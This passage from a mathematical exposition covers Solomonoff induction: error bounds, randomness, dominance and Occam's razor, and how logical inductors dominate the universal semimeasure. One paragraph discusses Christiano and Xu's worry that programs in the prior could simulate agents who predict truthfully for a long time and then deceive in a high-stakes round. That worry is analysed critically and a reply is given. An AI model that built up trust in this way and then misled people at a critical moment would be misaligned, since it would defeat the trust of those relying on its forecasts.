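Solomonoff published this theorem in 1978. The expected total is at most (1/2)·ln 2·K(μ) plus a constant. Since the expected total is finite, the total is finite with μ-probability 1, so its terms tend to zero and M's forecasts converge to μ's.

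The same steps work for any mixture. For example, an even mixture of a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 75% of the time gives heads a probability of 0.625 in the first round. If the second coin generates the tosses, the true probability is 0.75. The relative entropy is then 0.0354, and twice the squared difference is 0.0313. Since w is 1/2, the expected relative entropies over all rounds add up to at most ln 2, or about 0.693, and the expected squared differences add up to at most half that, about 0.347.

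With w = 2^-20, the expected total of the squared differences is at most 6.93. M's forecast therefore differs from μ's by 0.1 or more in at most 693 rounds on average.

Hutter later strengthened the result by replacing the squared difference with the Hellinger distance:

h_t = ( √M_t(0) − √μ_t(0) )² + ( √M_t(1) − √μ_t(1) )²

The Hellinger distance is also at most d_t, so its expected total is at most ln(1/w), and the bound holds for any finite number of symbols. It is much more sensitive to small probabilities than the squared difference is. If μ gives a symbol probability 0 and M gives it 0.0001, the squared difference is only 0.00000001, but the corresponding term in the Hellinger distance is 0.0001.

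Hutter's bound implies that the ratio M_t(b)/μ_t(b), for the bit b that occurs, tends to 1 with probability 1. Péter Gács had already proved this convergence, but Hutter's bound also limits the number of rounds in which the ratio is far from 1.

A bound on the expected total still allows a much larger total on an unlucky run. For w = 2^-20, the expected Hellinger total is at most 13.9, and Markov's inequality shows only that the total reaches twice that with probability at most 1/2. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2006) lowers this bound on the probability to 1/1024. In general, the total exceeds ln(1/w) by c or more with probability at most e^(−c/2).

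Their proof introduces a third forecaster R, who gives each symbol a probability proportional to √(M_t·μ_t). These square roots add up to at most e^(−h_t/2), so scaling them up to a total of 1 multiplies each by at least e^(h_t/2). If H is the total of the h_t along a string x, then

R(x) ≥ √( M(x)·μ(x) ) · e^(H/2) ≥ √w · μ(x) · e^(H/2)

R's probabilities for all strings of a given length sum to 1. Summing the inequality over those strings shows that the average of e^(H/2) under μ is at most 1/√w. Markov's inequality, applied to e^(H/2) instead of H, then gives the stated probability.

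M can also predict well when the source is uncomputable, such as a coin whose bias has digits that no program can print. Laplace's rule is still computable, so M dominates it, and the rule is never more than log2(n + 1) bits behind any coin after n tosses. If M dominates Laplace's rule with constant 2^-50, then M is at most 60 bits behind the coin after 1,023 tosses and at most 70 bits behind after 1,048,575. By the same inequalities, the expected squared difference between the forecasts, averaged over the tosses, is at most about 0.02 in the first case and 0.000023 in the second. Rathmanner and Hutter state the general result, in which any computable mixture, including one over a continuous range of sources, can replace Laplace's rule.

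### When the errors come

The bound on total error does not determine when the errors occur. In an example of Hutter's, the error is 1/√t when the round number t is a cube and 0 otherwise. The errors add up to about 2.6, yet the error in round one million is 0.001, a thousand times as large as 1/t. Hutter used the example to correct a claim in a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi that the expected squared error falls faster than 1/t. Errors as large as 1/t can keep occurring, but only in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero.

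M's errors are uneven, even on a sequence as simple as 1111…. After n 1s, M gives a 0 a probability of 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor, because a program can print n 1s followed by a 0 if it contains a description of n. Some numbers have much shorter descriptions than others of similar size, so M gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093.

The peaks can be much higher than the values around them. If n = 2^k, a program can specify n by encoding k, which takes at most about 2·log2 k bits. The probability of a 0 is then at least a constant times 1/k². For n = 2^20, a little over a million, 1/k² is 1/400, whereas for most numbers of that size 2^-K(n) is around one in a million or less.

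Rathmanner and Hutter defend this behaviour, arguing that simple numbers are more likely to be significant in a world full of structure, and that the finite total keeps the peaks small and rare. They add that people often don't know exactly how many observations they have made. Someone who has seen roughly a million black ravens would have to average over many values of n, which would smooth the peaks.

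The past can also reduce the bound on future errors. Rathmanner and Hutter report that once x has occurred, the expected Hellinger total for all later rounds is at most

( K(μ | x) + K(n) )·ln 2 + a constant

where n is the length of x, and K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it can read x. Suppose the data repeat a single image that takes a million bits to describe. At the start, the bound on the total error is roughly 700,000. After one complete copy, a short program can reproduce the rest by repeating x, so K(μ | x) is small, and K(n) is at most a few dozen bits. If the future instead departs from the past in a complicated way, K(μ | x) can remain almost as large as K(μ).

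All these bounds count every round equally, though some forecasts matter more than others. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu argue that some short programs may simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could predict our data correctly for a long time and then mislead us in a high-stakes round. The limit on total surprise allows this, because one such error may add only a few bits. One reply is that a misleading program and the true one keep the same relative weights while they make the same forecasts. If the true source is deterministic, misleading programs can push the forecast for the true bit below 1/2 only if their combined initial weight is at least as large as the true source's. The disagreement is then over whether misleading programs that short exist.

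### Symbols that do not occur

The ratio of M's forecast to μ's tends to 1 for the symbols that occur, but it can grow without limit for symbols that do not occur. In Hutter's example, the probability of a 1 in round t is 1/(2t³) under μ and 1/(2t²) under a second measure, ρ. The sequence of all 0s has probability 0.450 under μ and 0.358 under ρ, so it is an ordinary outcome under either.

Let ξ be the even mixture of μ and ρ. After a long run of 0s, the weight of ρ settles at about 44%, because both measures have predicted the 0s almost equally well. But in round t, ρ's probability for a 1 is t times as large as μ's, so nearly all of ξ's probability for a 1 comes from ρ. In round 1,000, μ gives a 1 a probability of 5 in ten billion, and ξ gives it about 2,200 in ten billion, 443 times as much. In round 1,000,000 the factor is about 443,000.

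The difference between the two forecasts still tends to zero, as the theorem requires. On a run of 0s, the error in forecasting the next 0 is negligible. The factor of 443 matters only to someone with a very large stake in whether a 1 appears. Hutter and Muchnik show that the same thing happens with M itself, whose probability for a 1 after n 0s exceeds this μ's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n.

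### Sequences that look random to M

By Solomonoff's theorem, convergence holds with probability 1, but it can still fail on a set of sequences with total probability 0. Determining whether these exceptions are all nonrandom requires a precise definition of randomness for a single infinite sequence, which can be given in terms of M.

For a computable measure μ, an infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random if there is a constant c such that

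M(x) ≤ c·μ(x) for every beginning x of the sequence

This is the dominance inequality in reverse, and it only has to hold along one sequence. It means that μ's total surprise never exceeds M's by more than log2 c bits. The smallest bound that works is the sequence's randomness deficiency. When μ is the fair coin, 010101… is not random, because the coin's total surprise rises by 1 bit per toss while M's stays bounded. A sequence is random for the fair coin exactly when the monotone complexity of its first n bits is within a constant of n for every n, so that no program can describe them much more briefly than by listing them. Such a sequence passes every randomness test that a program can carry out, including the law of large numbers.

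The definition would be useless if typical sequences from μ failed it. But μ gives a probability of at most 2^-k to the event that M is ever k or more bits ahead. To prove this, collect all the strings x at which M first gets that far ahead, meaning that

M(x) ≥ 2^k·μ(x)

and no shorter beginning of x satisfies the same inequality. None of these strings is the beginning of another. By the semimeasure inequality, a string's value is at least the sum of the values of any such non-overlapping extensions, so the values M(x) in the collection add up to at most M(∅), which is at most 1. Therefore

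sum of μ(x) ≤ 2^-k · sum of M(x) ≤ 2^-k

The left side is the probability under μ that M ever gets k bits ahead, so a lead of 10 bits at any time has probability at most 1/1024. The earlier bound from Markov's inequality applied only at a fixed number of rounds, while this one covers all rounds at once. On a sequence that is not random, for every k, M gets at least k bits ahead at some point. The set of all such sequences therefore has probability at most 2^-k for every k, so its probability is 0.

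On a sequence that is random with respect to μ, dominance limits how far M's total surprise can rise above μ's, and randomness limits how far it can fall below. The two totals therefore stay within a fixed number of bits of each other. Their forecasts need not converge, though, because M's gains and losses relative to μ can keep cancelling forever.

Hutter illustrates the cancellation with two coins that give 1 probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. On 010101…, both coins and their even mixture have the same total surprise after every even number of bits, and the mixture's total never differs from either coin's by more than 1 bit. Yet the mixture's forecast for a 1 alternates forever between 1/2 and 3/8, so it converges to neither 1/4 nor 3/4. If randomness were judged relative to M instead of the two-coin mixture, 010101… would not count as random for either coin. For a mixture over all coins of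 rational bias, Hutter proves convergence on every sequence that is random relative to that mixture. Both mixtures dominate their members, so dominance alone could not settle the question for M.

Hutter and Muchnik settled the question for some universal semimeasures. They build a sequence α one bit at a time. Bit n is 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2^-n, and 1 otherwise. In the second case, the string ending in 1 has a probability of at most 2^-n, because the strings ending in 0 and 1 together have at most the probability of the string before them, which is at most 2^-(n−1). M therefore gives the first n bits of α a probability of at most 2^-n, which is the fair coin's probability, so α is random with c = 1.

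They then order infinite sequences as in a dictionary, with 0 before 1. Let ν(x) be the probability that fair coin tosses begin with x and form a sequence that comes before α. As a program's estimates of M rise, its estimates of α can only move later in this order, so its estimates of ν can only rise, and ν is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Whenever the next bit of α is 0, every sequence that matches α up to that bit but then has a 1 comes after α, so ν assigns probability 1 to that 0.

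Now consider the mixture

M′ = (8/9)·ν + (1/9)·M

M′ is lower semicomputable and dominates everything that M dominates, with at most log2 9, or about 3.17, extra bits of surprise, so it is universal. But whenever a 0 in α is followed by a 1, M′ gives that 0 a probability of at least 2/3, while the fair coin gives it 1/2. Because α is random, this happens in about a quarter of all rounds, so the forecasts of M′ on α never converge to 1/2. M′ gains at least 0.415 bits on the coin in each of these rounds and loses the gains in other rounds.

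The fair coin produces α with probability 0, so Solomonoff's theorem still holds. Lattimore and Hutter extended the negative result in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*. They proved that no universal mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences, so choosing a different universal machine does not help.

By giving up some universality, Hutter and Muchnik construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure W whose forecasts converge to μ's on every μ-random sequence, for every computable μ. W is a mixture of semimeasures, each of which either is a measure or behaves like one up to some length and gives longer strings probability 0. These include all the computable measures, so W still dominates every one of them. Unlike M, W does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The larger class that makes M universal is a disadvantage for this kind of convergence.

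### Convergence without a constant

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives convergence without a dominance constant, because it requires only that μ be absolutely continuous with respect to the forecaster's measure. The convergence applies to predictions of both the next bit and events arbitrarily far in the future.

Dominance implies absolute continuity, so this result also applies to the normalised version of M. Rathmanner and Hutter use it to show how a generalisation such as "all ravens are black" can gain support. Suppose some computable μ generates the observations and gives probability 1 to the event that no non-black raven ever appears. Then M's probability for this event, which concerns the whole infinite future, tends to 1. The observations need not be independent, and the frequency of ravens among them may change over time.

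Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives no rate, however, and absolute continuity is not enough to guarantee one. Suppose the forecaster always predicts a fair coin, and the data come from μ, the earlier measure that places the first 1 at position k with probability 1/(k(k + 1)) and tosses a fair coin afterwards. The forecasts of the two measures agree after the first 1, but before it appears they differ by at least 1/4 once there have been two or more 0s. The average position of the first 1 is the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite, so the expected number of rounds in which the forecasts differ by 1/4 or more is also infinite.

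If the forecaster dominated μ with constant w, Solomonoff's argument would limit that expected number to 8·ln(1/w). For w = 2^-20, the limit is about 111 rounds. A forecaster needs the constant to know how much error to expect before seeing any data.

### Dominance or simplicity

Rathmanner and Hutter see M's success as a justification of Occam's razor. They begin by assigning equal probability to all programs of some large length ℓ. If a shorter program p prints the data, so does every extension of p to length ℓ. There are 2^(ℓ − |p|) such extensions, so p receives a total probability of 2^-|p|. A 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. In their view, treating all programs of length ℓ alike thus leads to a predictor that favours simple explanations.

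Sterkenburg replies that the proof that M predicts well does not use simplicity. M is reliable because of dominance, which it has whether one describes it with coin flips and short programs or as a mixture with some other weights. He therefore finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation. Wood and colleagues also call dominance over the other priors the essential property of Solomonoff's prior.

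The proofs support Sterkenburg on convergence. They use only the number w from M, so they would also work with weights of 1/(i(i + 1)) on a list of hypotheses in any order, even one that put complicated hypotheses first.

Favoring simplicity without dominance is also not enough for good prediction. Hutter warns that although M(x) is roughly 2^-K(x), predictions based on 2^-K(x) can be much worse. One reason is that K takes only integer values. If a forecaster replaced M(x0) and M(x1) with 2^-K(x0) and 2^-K(x1), and scaled them to add up to 1, every forecast would have the form 1/(1 + 2^j) for some integer j. The closest possible forecasts to 3/4 would be 2/3 and 4/5, so the forecasts could never converge to the true probability for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time.

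Simplicity more plausibly explains how fast M learns. The bounds on error are proportional to ln(1/w), and w is about 2^-K(μ), so a source with a 10-bit description has a bound one tenth as large as a source with a 100-bit description, apart from the constant. The weights in an infinite mixture cannot all be equal, so some hypotheses must get more weight than others, but this doesn't determine which. Sterkenburg points out that every probability assignment corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every predictor favours what is simple by its own measure. To give advice on choosing a prior, a defender of Occam's razor would need a reason to prefer one measure of simplicity over the others.

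## How logical induction uses dominance

A forecaster can be uncertain about mathematics as well as about data. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give "it is a 7" a probability of about 10%. The ordinary rules of probability forbid this. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so it must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2". *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to such claims and revises them day by day. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the theory as one way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

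One requirement for a good reasoner in "Logical Induction" is that the reasoner's beliefs, given enough time to think, should dominate the universal semimeasure M. The paper proves that the limits of a logical inductor's probabilities do.

### Prices for sentences

A market gives each logical sentence φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. It might list, on day n, every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. (Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.)

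A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares at each day's prices. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The number of shares it trades must also vary continuously with the prices. Without that condition, a market might have no safe price for a sentence χ that means "the price of χ is below 50 cents". A trader could buy χ below 50 cents, sell it at 50 cents or more, and profit either way. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between.

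Many sentences remain undecided on any given day, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in every plausible world. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth across all days and plausible worlds is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

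Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose 50 cents on each share. Afterwards every share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

Traders can also profit from sentences that no proof ever settles. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but decide neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid out only on proofs, its prices would predict whether a sentence is provable. Valuing shares by their worth in plausible worlds instead lets unprovable sentences keep positive probabilities and makes the probabilities of φ and "not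 φ" add up to 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor. They also prove that each sentence's price converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices, written P∞, form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms.

### A cap on winnings

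If ν dominates μ with constant c, a bettor who starts with $1 and bets by μ at prices set by ν never has more than 1/c dollars. The logical induction criterion also caps the winnings of every efficient trader whose losses are limited, but it requires only that some cap exists, while the bettor's cap is fixed in advance by c. Each of the bettor's bets is settled when the next bit arrives, whereas a trader may hold shares that no proof ever settles, or sell them later at another price.

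The standard way of building a logical inductor does supply a figure. *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017) describes the construction for a wide class of spaces, including infinite sequences of bits or of numbers between 0 and 1, and ignores limits on computing time. In Kosoy's terms, a market "dominates" a trader if the trader's winnings are bounded or its losses are unbounded. This is the logical induction criterion for a single trader, not an inequality between two measures.

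The construction takes any infinite list of traders and scales down their trades so that no trader can lose more than a fixed budget. It then combines the traders into one firm, giving them positive weights small enough that the firm's total possible loss is finite. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that each day there are prices at which the firm gains nothing in any remaining world.

Suppose the traders' budgets, each multiplied by that trader's weight, add up to $2. If a trader with weight 1/1000 never exhausts its budget and wins W dollars, it contributes W/1000 to the firm's total, and the other traders together lose at most $2. The firm's total is never positive, so W is at most 2,000. A mixture's bound works the same way, because the mixture contains a thousandth of the probability of a member with weight 1/1000, just as the firm contains a thousandth of the trader's holdings.

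### Why limiting prices stay above zero

A logical inductor can break Cromwell's rule on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market is a logical inductor, so one could set every price on day 23 to zero and still have one. To prove this, they take a trader that exploits one version of the market and write that version's prices for the altered days into its program. In the other version, the trader then makes the same trades on all the unaltered days, so its net worth changes by at most a fixed amount and it exploits that version too.

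In the limit, however, P∞(φ) is above 0 unless the axioms refute φ, and below 1 unless they prove it. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share of φ when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price tended to zero, the trader would buy an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. If the axioms do not refute φ, there is always a plausible world in which φ is true and each share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market.

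The stronger results use a family of traders, one for each whole number k, that a single efficient program can run. Against a logical inductor, no such family can have every trader risk at most $1 while each trader k is at some point worth at least k dollars in some plausible world. If one did, a single trader could combine its members by adding 2^-j times trader j·2^j for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The combined trader would risk at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. For j = 10, trader 10,240 at a scale of 1/1,024 would contribute at least $10 in some plausible world, and the others could subtract at most $1. Larger values of j give ever larger profits, so the combined trader would exploit the market.

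Garrabrant and colleagues use such a family to prove what they call Occam bounds. There is a constant C > 0 such that

P∞(φ) ≥ C·2^-κ(φ)

for every sentence φ that the axioms do not refute. Here κ(φ) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs φ. Likewise, P∞(φ) is at most 1 − C·2^-κ(φ) if the axioms do not prove φ.

For the lower bound, trader k buys up to k + 1 shares in each sentence whose price is below 2^-κ(φ)/(k + 1). It spends at most 2^-κ(φ) dollars on each sentence and, by the Kraft inequality, at most $1 altogether. If no C worked, every trader k would eventually buy all k + 1 shares in some sentence that the axioms do not refute. In a plausible world where that sentence is true, the trader's net worth would be at least k dollars. The trader uses estimates of 2^-κ(φ) that rise toward the true value, so it never exceeds these spending limits.

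The Occam bounds do not guarantee positive probability to theories with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the axioms were independent under P∞, each with probability 1/2, their joint probability would be 0. Uniform non-dogmatism rules this out. For any sequence φ1, φ2, … that a program can list and that is consistent with the axioms, there is an ε > 0 such that P∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n. If φ_n is the conjunction of the first n axioms of a new theory, then all its axioms together have probability at least ε.

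In this proof, trader k buys at most k + 1 shares, choosing sentences on the list that cost less than 1/(k + 1). If the limiting prices came arbitrarily close to zero, each trader k would buy all k + 1 shares for at most $1, and the shares would pay k + 1 dollars in a world that makes the whole list true. The program that produces the list may be slow, so the trader uses trivially true sentences on days when no new sentence is ready. It also returns to each sentence infinitely often, in case its price falls late.

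### Why P∞ dominates M

To use P∞ for predicting data, add symbols b1, b2, … that the axioms do not mention, where b_i means "bit i is 1". Let P∞(x) be the limiting probability that these bits begin with the string x. For example, P∞(011) is the probability of the sentence "not b1, and b2, and b3". Since P∞ is consistent, these values form a measure. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for some constant C > 0,

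P∞(x) ≥ C·M(x) for every string x

The Occam bounds are too weak to give this result. M gives every run of n 1s at least some fixed positive probability, but the Occam bound for the corresponding sentence is about 2^-K(n), which gets arbitrarily close to zero. Uniform non-dogmatism covers the sequence of all 1s and every other computable sequence, but with a different ε for each. Dominating M requires one constant that works for all strings, including typical sequences of coin flips.

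The proof uses another family of traders, each with $1 to spend. On day n, trader k estimates M(x) from below for each of the first n strings x. It buys the sentence for x when the price is below 1/(2(k + 1)) times the estimate. If its budget allows, it buys a full share per day when the price is at most half that threshold, and a fraction of a share at prices in between, so that its trades vary continuously with the price.

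When k = 9, the threshold is 1/20 of the estimate. If the estimate of M(x) is 1/100, the trader buys at prices below 0.05 cents. A share pays at least 1 cent on average under M, more than twenty times its price. So once the trader has spent 50 cents, the average payout of its shares under M is at least $10.

If P∞ did not dominate M, the trader's average payout would eventually reach $10. Some string x would have P∞(x) < M(x)/80. From some day on, the price of x would be below M(x)/80 and the estimate would be at least M(x)/2. The price would then be less than 1/40 of the estimate, so the trader would buy a full share every day if its budget allowed. While the average payout is below $10, the trader has spent less than 50 cents, and its budget allows at least half a share a day. Each such purchase raises the average by at least M(x)/2, so the average reaches $10 after finitely many days.

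Because the average payout is $10, some sequence pays at least $10. M describes a source of finite or infinite sequences, and a share in x pays $1 if the sequence begins with x. If the best-paying sequence is finite, any infinite continuation pays at least as much, because the trader has only bought shares. The axioms don't constrain the symbols b_i, so each infinite sequence matches some plausible world. In the world that matches this one, the trader's net worth is at least 10 − 1 = 9 dollars. By the same reasoning, every trader k has a possible net worth of at least k dollars, and a combination of these traders would exploit the market.

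A cap on the combined trader's winnings puts a ceiling, in bits, on how much P∞'s surprise can exceed M's. Suppose the combined trader can never be more than $100 ahead. Trader 102·2^102 then cannot reach its target, because if it did, the combination would be at least $101 ahead. So P∞(x) is at least M(x)/(8(k + 1)) with k = 102·2^102, which gives a ceiling of about 112 bits. Much of that comes from making each weight in the combination half the previous one. With weights of 1/(j(j + 1)) on traders j²(j + 1), the same cap lowers the ceiling to about 23 bits.

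By transitivity, P∞ dominates every computable measure. Solomonoff's bounds on expected error therefore apply to P∞ too, with an extra log2(1/C) bits.

### Why M does not dominate P∞

The reverse inequality fails because P∞ gives positive probability to a set of sequences to which M gives probability zero. Given a numbering of all programs, let A0 contain the numbers of the programs that halt with output 0, and A1 the numbers of those that halt with output 1. The set consists of the sequences that separate A0 from A1, meaning that bit m is 0 for every m in A0 and 1 for every m in A1. If program m never halts or outputs something else, bit m can be either.

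No program can compute a separating sequence. If one did, we could write a program that looks up its own bit in the sequence and outputs the opposite. If its bit were 1, it would output 0, so its bit should have been 0. A bit of 0 leads to the same contradiction. Two sets that no computable sequence separates are called recursively inseparable.

A program can still list the conditions for separating A0 and A1. It runs all programs in parallel, adds "b_m" to the list when program m outputs 1, and adds "not b_m" when program m outputs 0. These conditions never conflict. Uniform non-dogmatism therefore implies that P∞ gives positive probability to all of them holding together, and so to the set of separating sequences.

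Suppose M gave that set a probability of 0.5. The strings of a given length that begin a separating sequence have a total probability under M that falls towards 0.5 as the length grows, so at some length it is at most 0.6. A program can contain the finite list of these strings at that length. To choose a later bit n, the program approximates M from below on the strings' extensions to length n, until the estimates add up to more than 0.4. It then chooses the value of bit n with the larger share of this total, which is more than 0.2.

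If that value were wrong, all the separating sequences would have the other value at bit n. They would then have a total probability below 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, but we assumed 0.5. The program's choices are therefore always right, so it computes a separating sequence, which is impossible. The same proof works for any positive probability in place of 0.5, with the other numbers scaled to match.

If M dominated P∞ on strings, it would also dominate P∞ on the whole set of separating sequences, which it does not. So for any number of bits, there is a finite string on which M's surprise exceeds that of P∞ by more than that number. P∞ is limit-computable, like the normalised version of M, so there is another limit-computable measure whose surprise P∞'s exceeds by arbitrarily many bits.

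### Conditioning on arithmetic

A sequence can also record a truth value for every sentence of arithmetic, one bit per sentence. P∞ gives positive probability to the set of sequences that describe complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, but M gives that set probability 0. A program could compute a separating sequence from any such extension by looking up the truth value of each sentence "program m outputs 1". If M gave these extensions positive probability, it would therefore have to give the separating sequences positive probability too.

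This creates a problem for anyone who tries to turn M into a theory of mathematical belief by conditioning it on more axioms of arithmetic each day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the joint probability of these conditions must tend to zero, so the conditional probabilities may never converge. For instance, suppose the conditions have joint probability 0.09 with φ and 0.01 with "not φ" at one stage, then 0.001 and 0.009, then 0.0009 and 0.0001. Neither joint probability ever rises, but φ's conditional probability goes from 90% to 10% and back. These swings could continue forever only because both joint probabilities tend to zero.

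Under P∞, the joint probability of the axioms stays above some positive ε, so the conditional probability of each sentence converges. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that conditioning a logical inductor on one more axiom each day gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory, if a program can list the axioms efficiently. For example, one could start with no arithmetical axioms and add those of Peano arithmetic one a day. A single day's prices can still be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents while ψ costs 1 cent, the usual formula gives φ a probability of 12 conditional on ψ, so their definition caps the result at 1.

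The requirement that an infinite theory have positive probability is older than logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues credit its first formal statement to Abram Demski, who proposed a prior over logical theories in 2012. Demski's prior builds a theory by drawing sentences at random and rejecting those that contradict earlier ones. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes a modified version that draws programs that print lists of sentences, so a single draw can supply infinitely many axioms.

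*Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* shows that the modified prior dominates M. This holds because one possible draw is a program that feeds random bits to M's universal machine and asserts its output. Another possible draw asserts, for every arithmetical sentence φ, that φ is true exactly when the bit with φ's number is 1. This forces the data to describe a complete extension of Peano arithmetic, so the modified prior gives such extensions positive probability, and M does not dominate it.

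*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* turns the modified prior into a computable predictor whose estimates at step t have a margin of error of 2^-t. But Demski conjectured that natural approximations of the prior would predict arithmetic badly. A hypothesis can cover only some sentences, and one that covers few has little risk of being contradicted, whereas a trader in a market earns nothing if it doesn't trade.

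### Rules that cover only some of the bits

In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) suggested that M might be enough after all. The proposal was to number the sentences of arithmetic, search for proofs, and update M on the value of a bit whenever a proof settled the corresponding sentence. It assumed that M learns every computable regularity, including one that covers only some of the bits. Vanessa Kosoy replied that nobody had proved this, and cousin_it retracted the claim.

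Such learning can fail even in a mixture of two members, each with weight 1/2. Suppose the first member gives every even-numbered bit probability 1 of being 0 and every odd-numbered bit probability 1/2, and the second swaps these probabilities. If every bit is 0, the first member's weight falls to 1/3 after each odd-numbered bit and returns to 1/2 after each even-numbered one. The mixture therefore gives the next even-numbered bit a 2/3 probability of being 0, however long the pattern continues. Its total surprise still never exceeds either member's by more than 1 bit, as dominance requires.

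A logical inductor avoids this failure because a trader can bet on the even bits alone. If the prices for those bits remained wrong, the trader's profits would grow without limit, whatever happened to the odd bits. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, obtains a similar guarantee from dominance. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can consult the same oracle. It may answer at random in borderline cases, which prevents Putnam's kind of contradiction. With such an oracle, a predictor ξ can dominate a class that contains ξ and every measure that a program can compute from ξ's forecasts.

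A rule for the even bits can then be extended to a complete hypothesis by copying ξ on the odd bits. Any excess surprise of ξ over this hypothesis comes from the even bits. If dominance allows 20 bits of excess and the rule is always right, ξ can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, whatever the source of the odd bits. M has no such guarantee because its forecasts are not lower semicomputable, so a hypothesis that copies them may lie outside the class that M dominates.

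Kusum proves a more general bound for rules that only restrict the next bit's probability to a range. Let d_t be the distance from ξ's forecast in round t to the nearest point in the range. If the true source obeys the rule, then

E[ d_1² + d_2² + … ] ≤ (1/2)·ln 2·(K + C)

where K is the length of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant that does not depend on the rule.

The same technique shows that ξ's average forecast matches the frequency of 1s on every sequence. If 1s kept occurring more often than ξ predicts, a hypothesis that slightly raised ξ's forecasts would gain on ξ without limit, violating dominance. Let y set the size of the adjustment, and let A be the largest excess possible under dominance, measured in natural logarithms. After n rounds, the frequency of 1s can exceed the average forecast by at most A/(yn) + y. With a ceiling of 20 bits, A is 13.9, so for y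 = 1/256 the limit after a million rounds is about 0.0075. Lowering the forecasts instead gives a corresponding limit on how far the frequency can fall below the average forecast.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove related results for logical inductors. A logical inductor's average error repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, and it converges to zero if feedback on earlier sentences arrives soon enough. Kusum can prove convergence on every sequence because each bit is known before the next forecast.

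### The limit and the daily prices

Dominance holds for P∞, but not for the prices on a given day. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues construct gives positive prices to only finitely many sentences each day, so the surprise under that day's prices is infinite on all but finitely many strings. Even if a day's prices formed a measure that gave every string positive probability, the measure would be computable, and by Putnam's argument it could not dominate all computable measures.

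For the same reason, no program can calculate how long to wait for the prices to come within a chosen margin of their limits. If one could, P∞ would be computable. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor convergence bounds. The theorems about P∞ would all still hold if the prices were zero for the first billion days.

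The constant C can be arbitrarily small, depending on the logical inductor. For any measure, any finite set of strings and any margin of error, some logical inductor's limit agrees with the measure on those strings to within that margin. One can build this inductor by adding a trader with a much larger budget than the others. The trader buys when a price is below its target and sells when it is above. For example, an inductor's limit might give the string 1 a probability of one in a million. If M gives that string a probability of 1/4, the upper bound on the inductor's excess surprise is at least 17.9 bits.

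This freedom does not extend to whole infinite sequences. If P∞ gave positive probability to a single sequence, then after some beginning of that sequence, it would give the rest a conditional probability above 1/2. Each later bit would then be the more likely one under P∞ given that beginning, so the sequence would be limit-computable, like P∞. Every logical inductor's limit therefore gives probability 0 to any sequence that is not limit-computable, and its total surprise on such a sequence exceeds that of a forecaster who is certain of the sequence by an unlimited number of bits.
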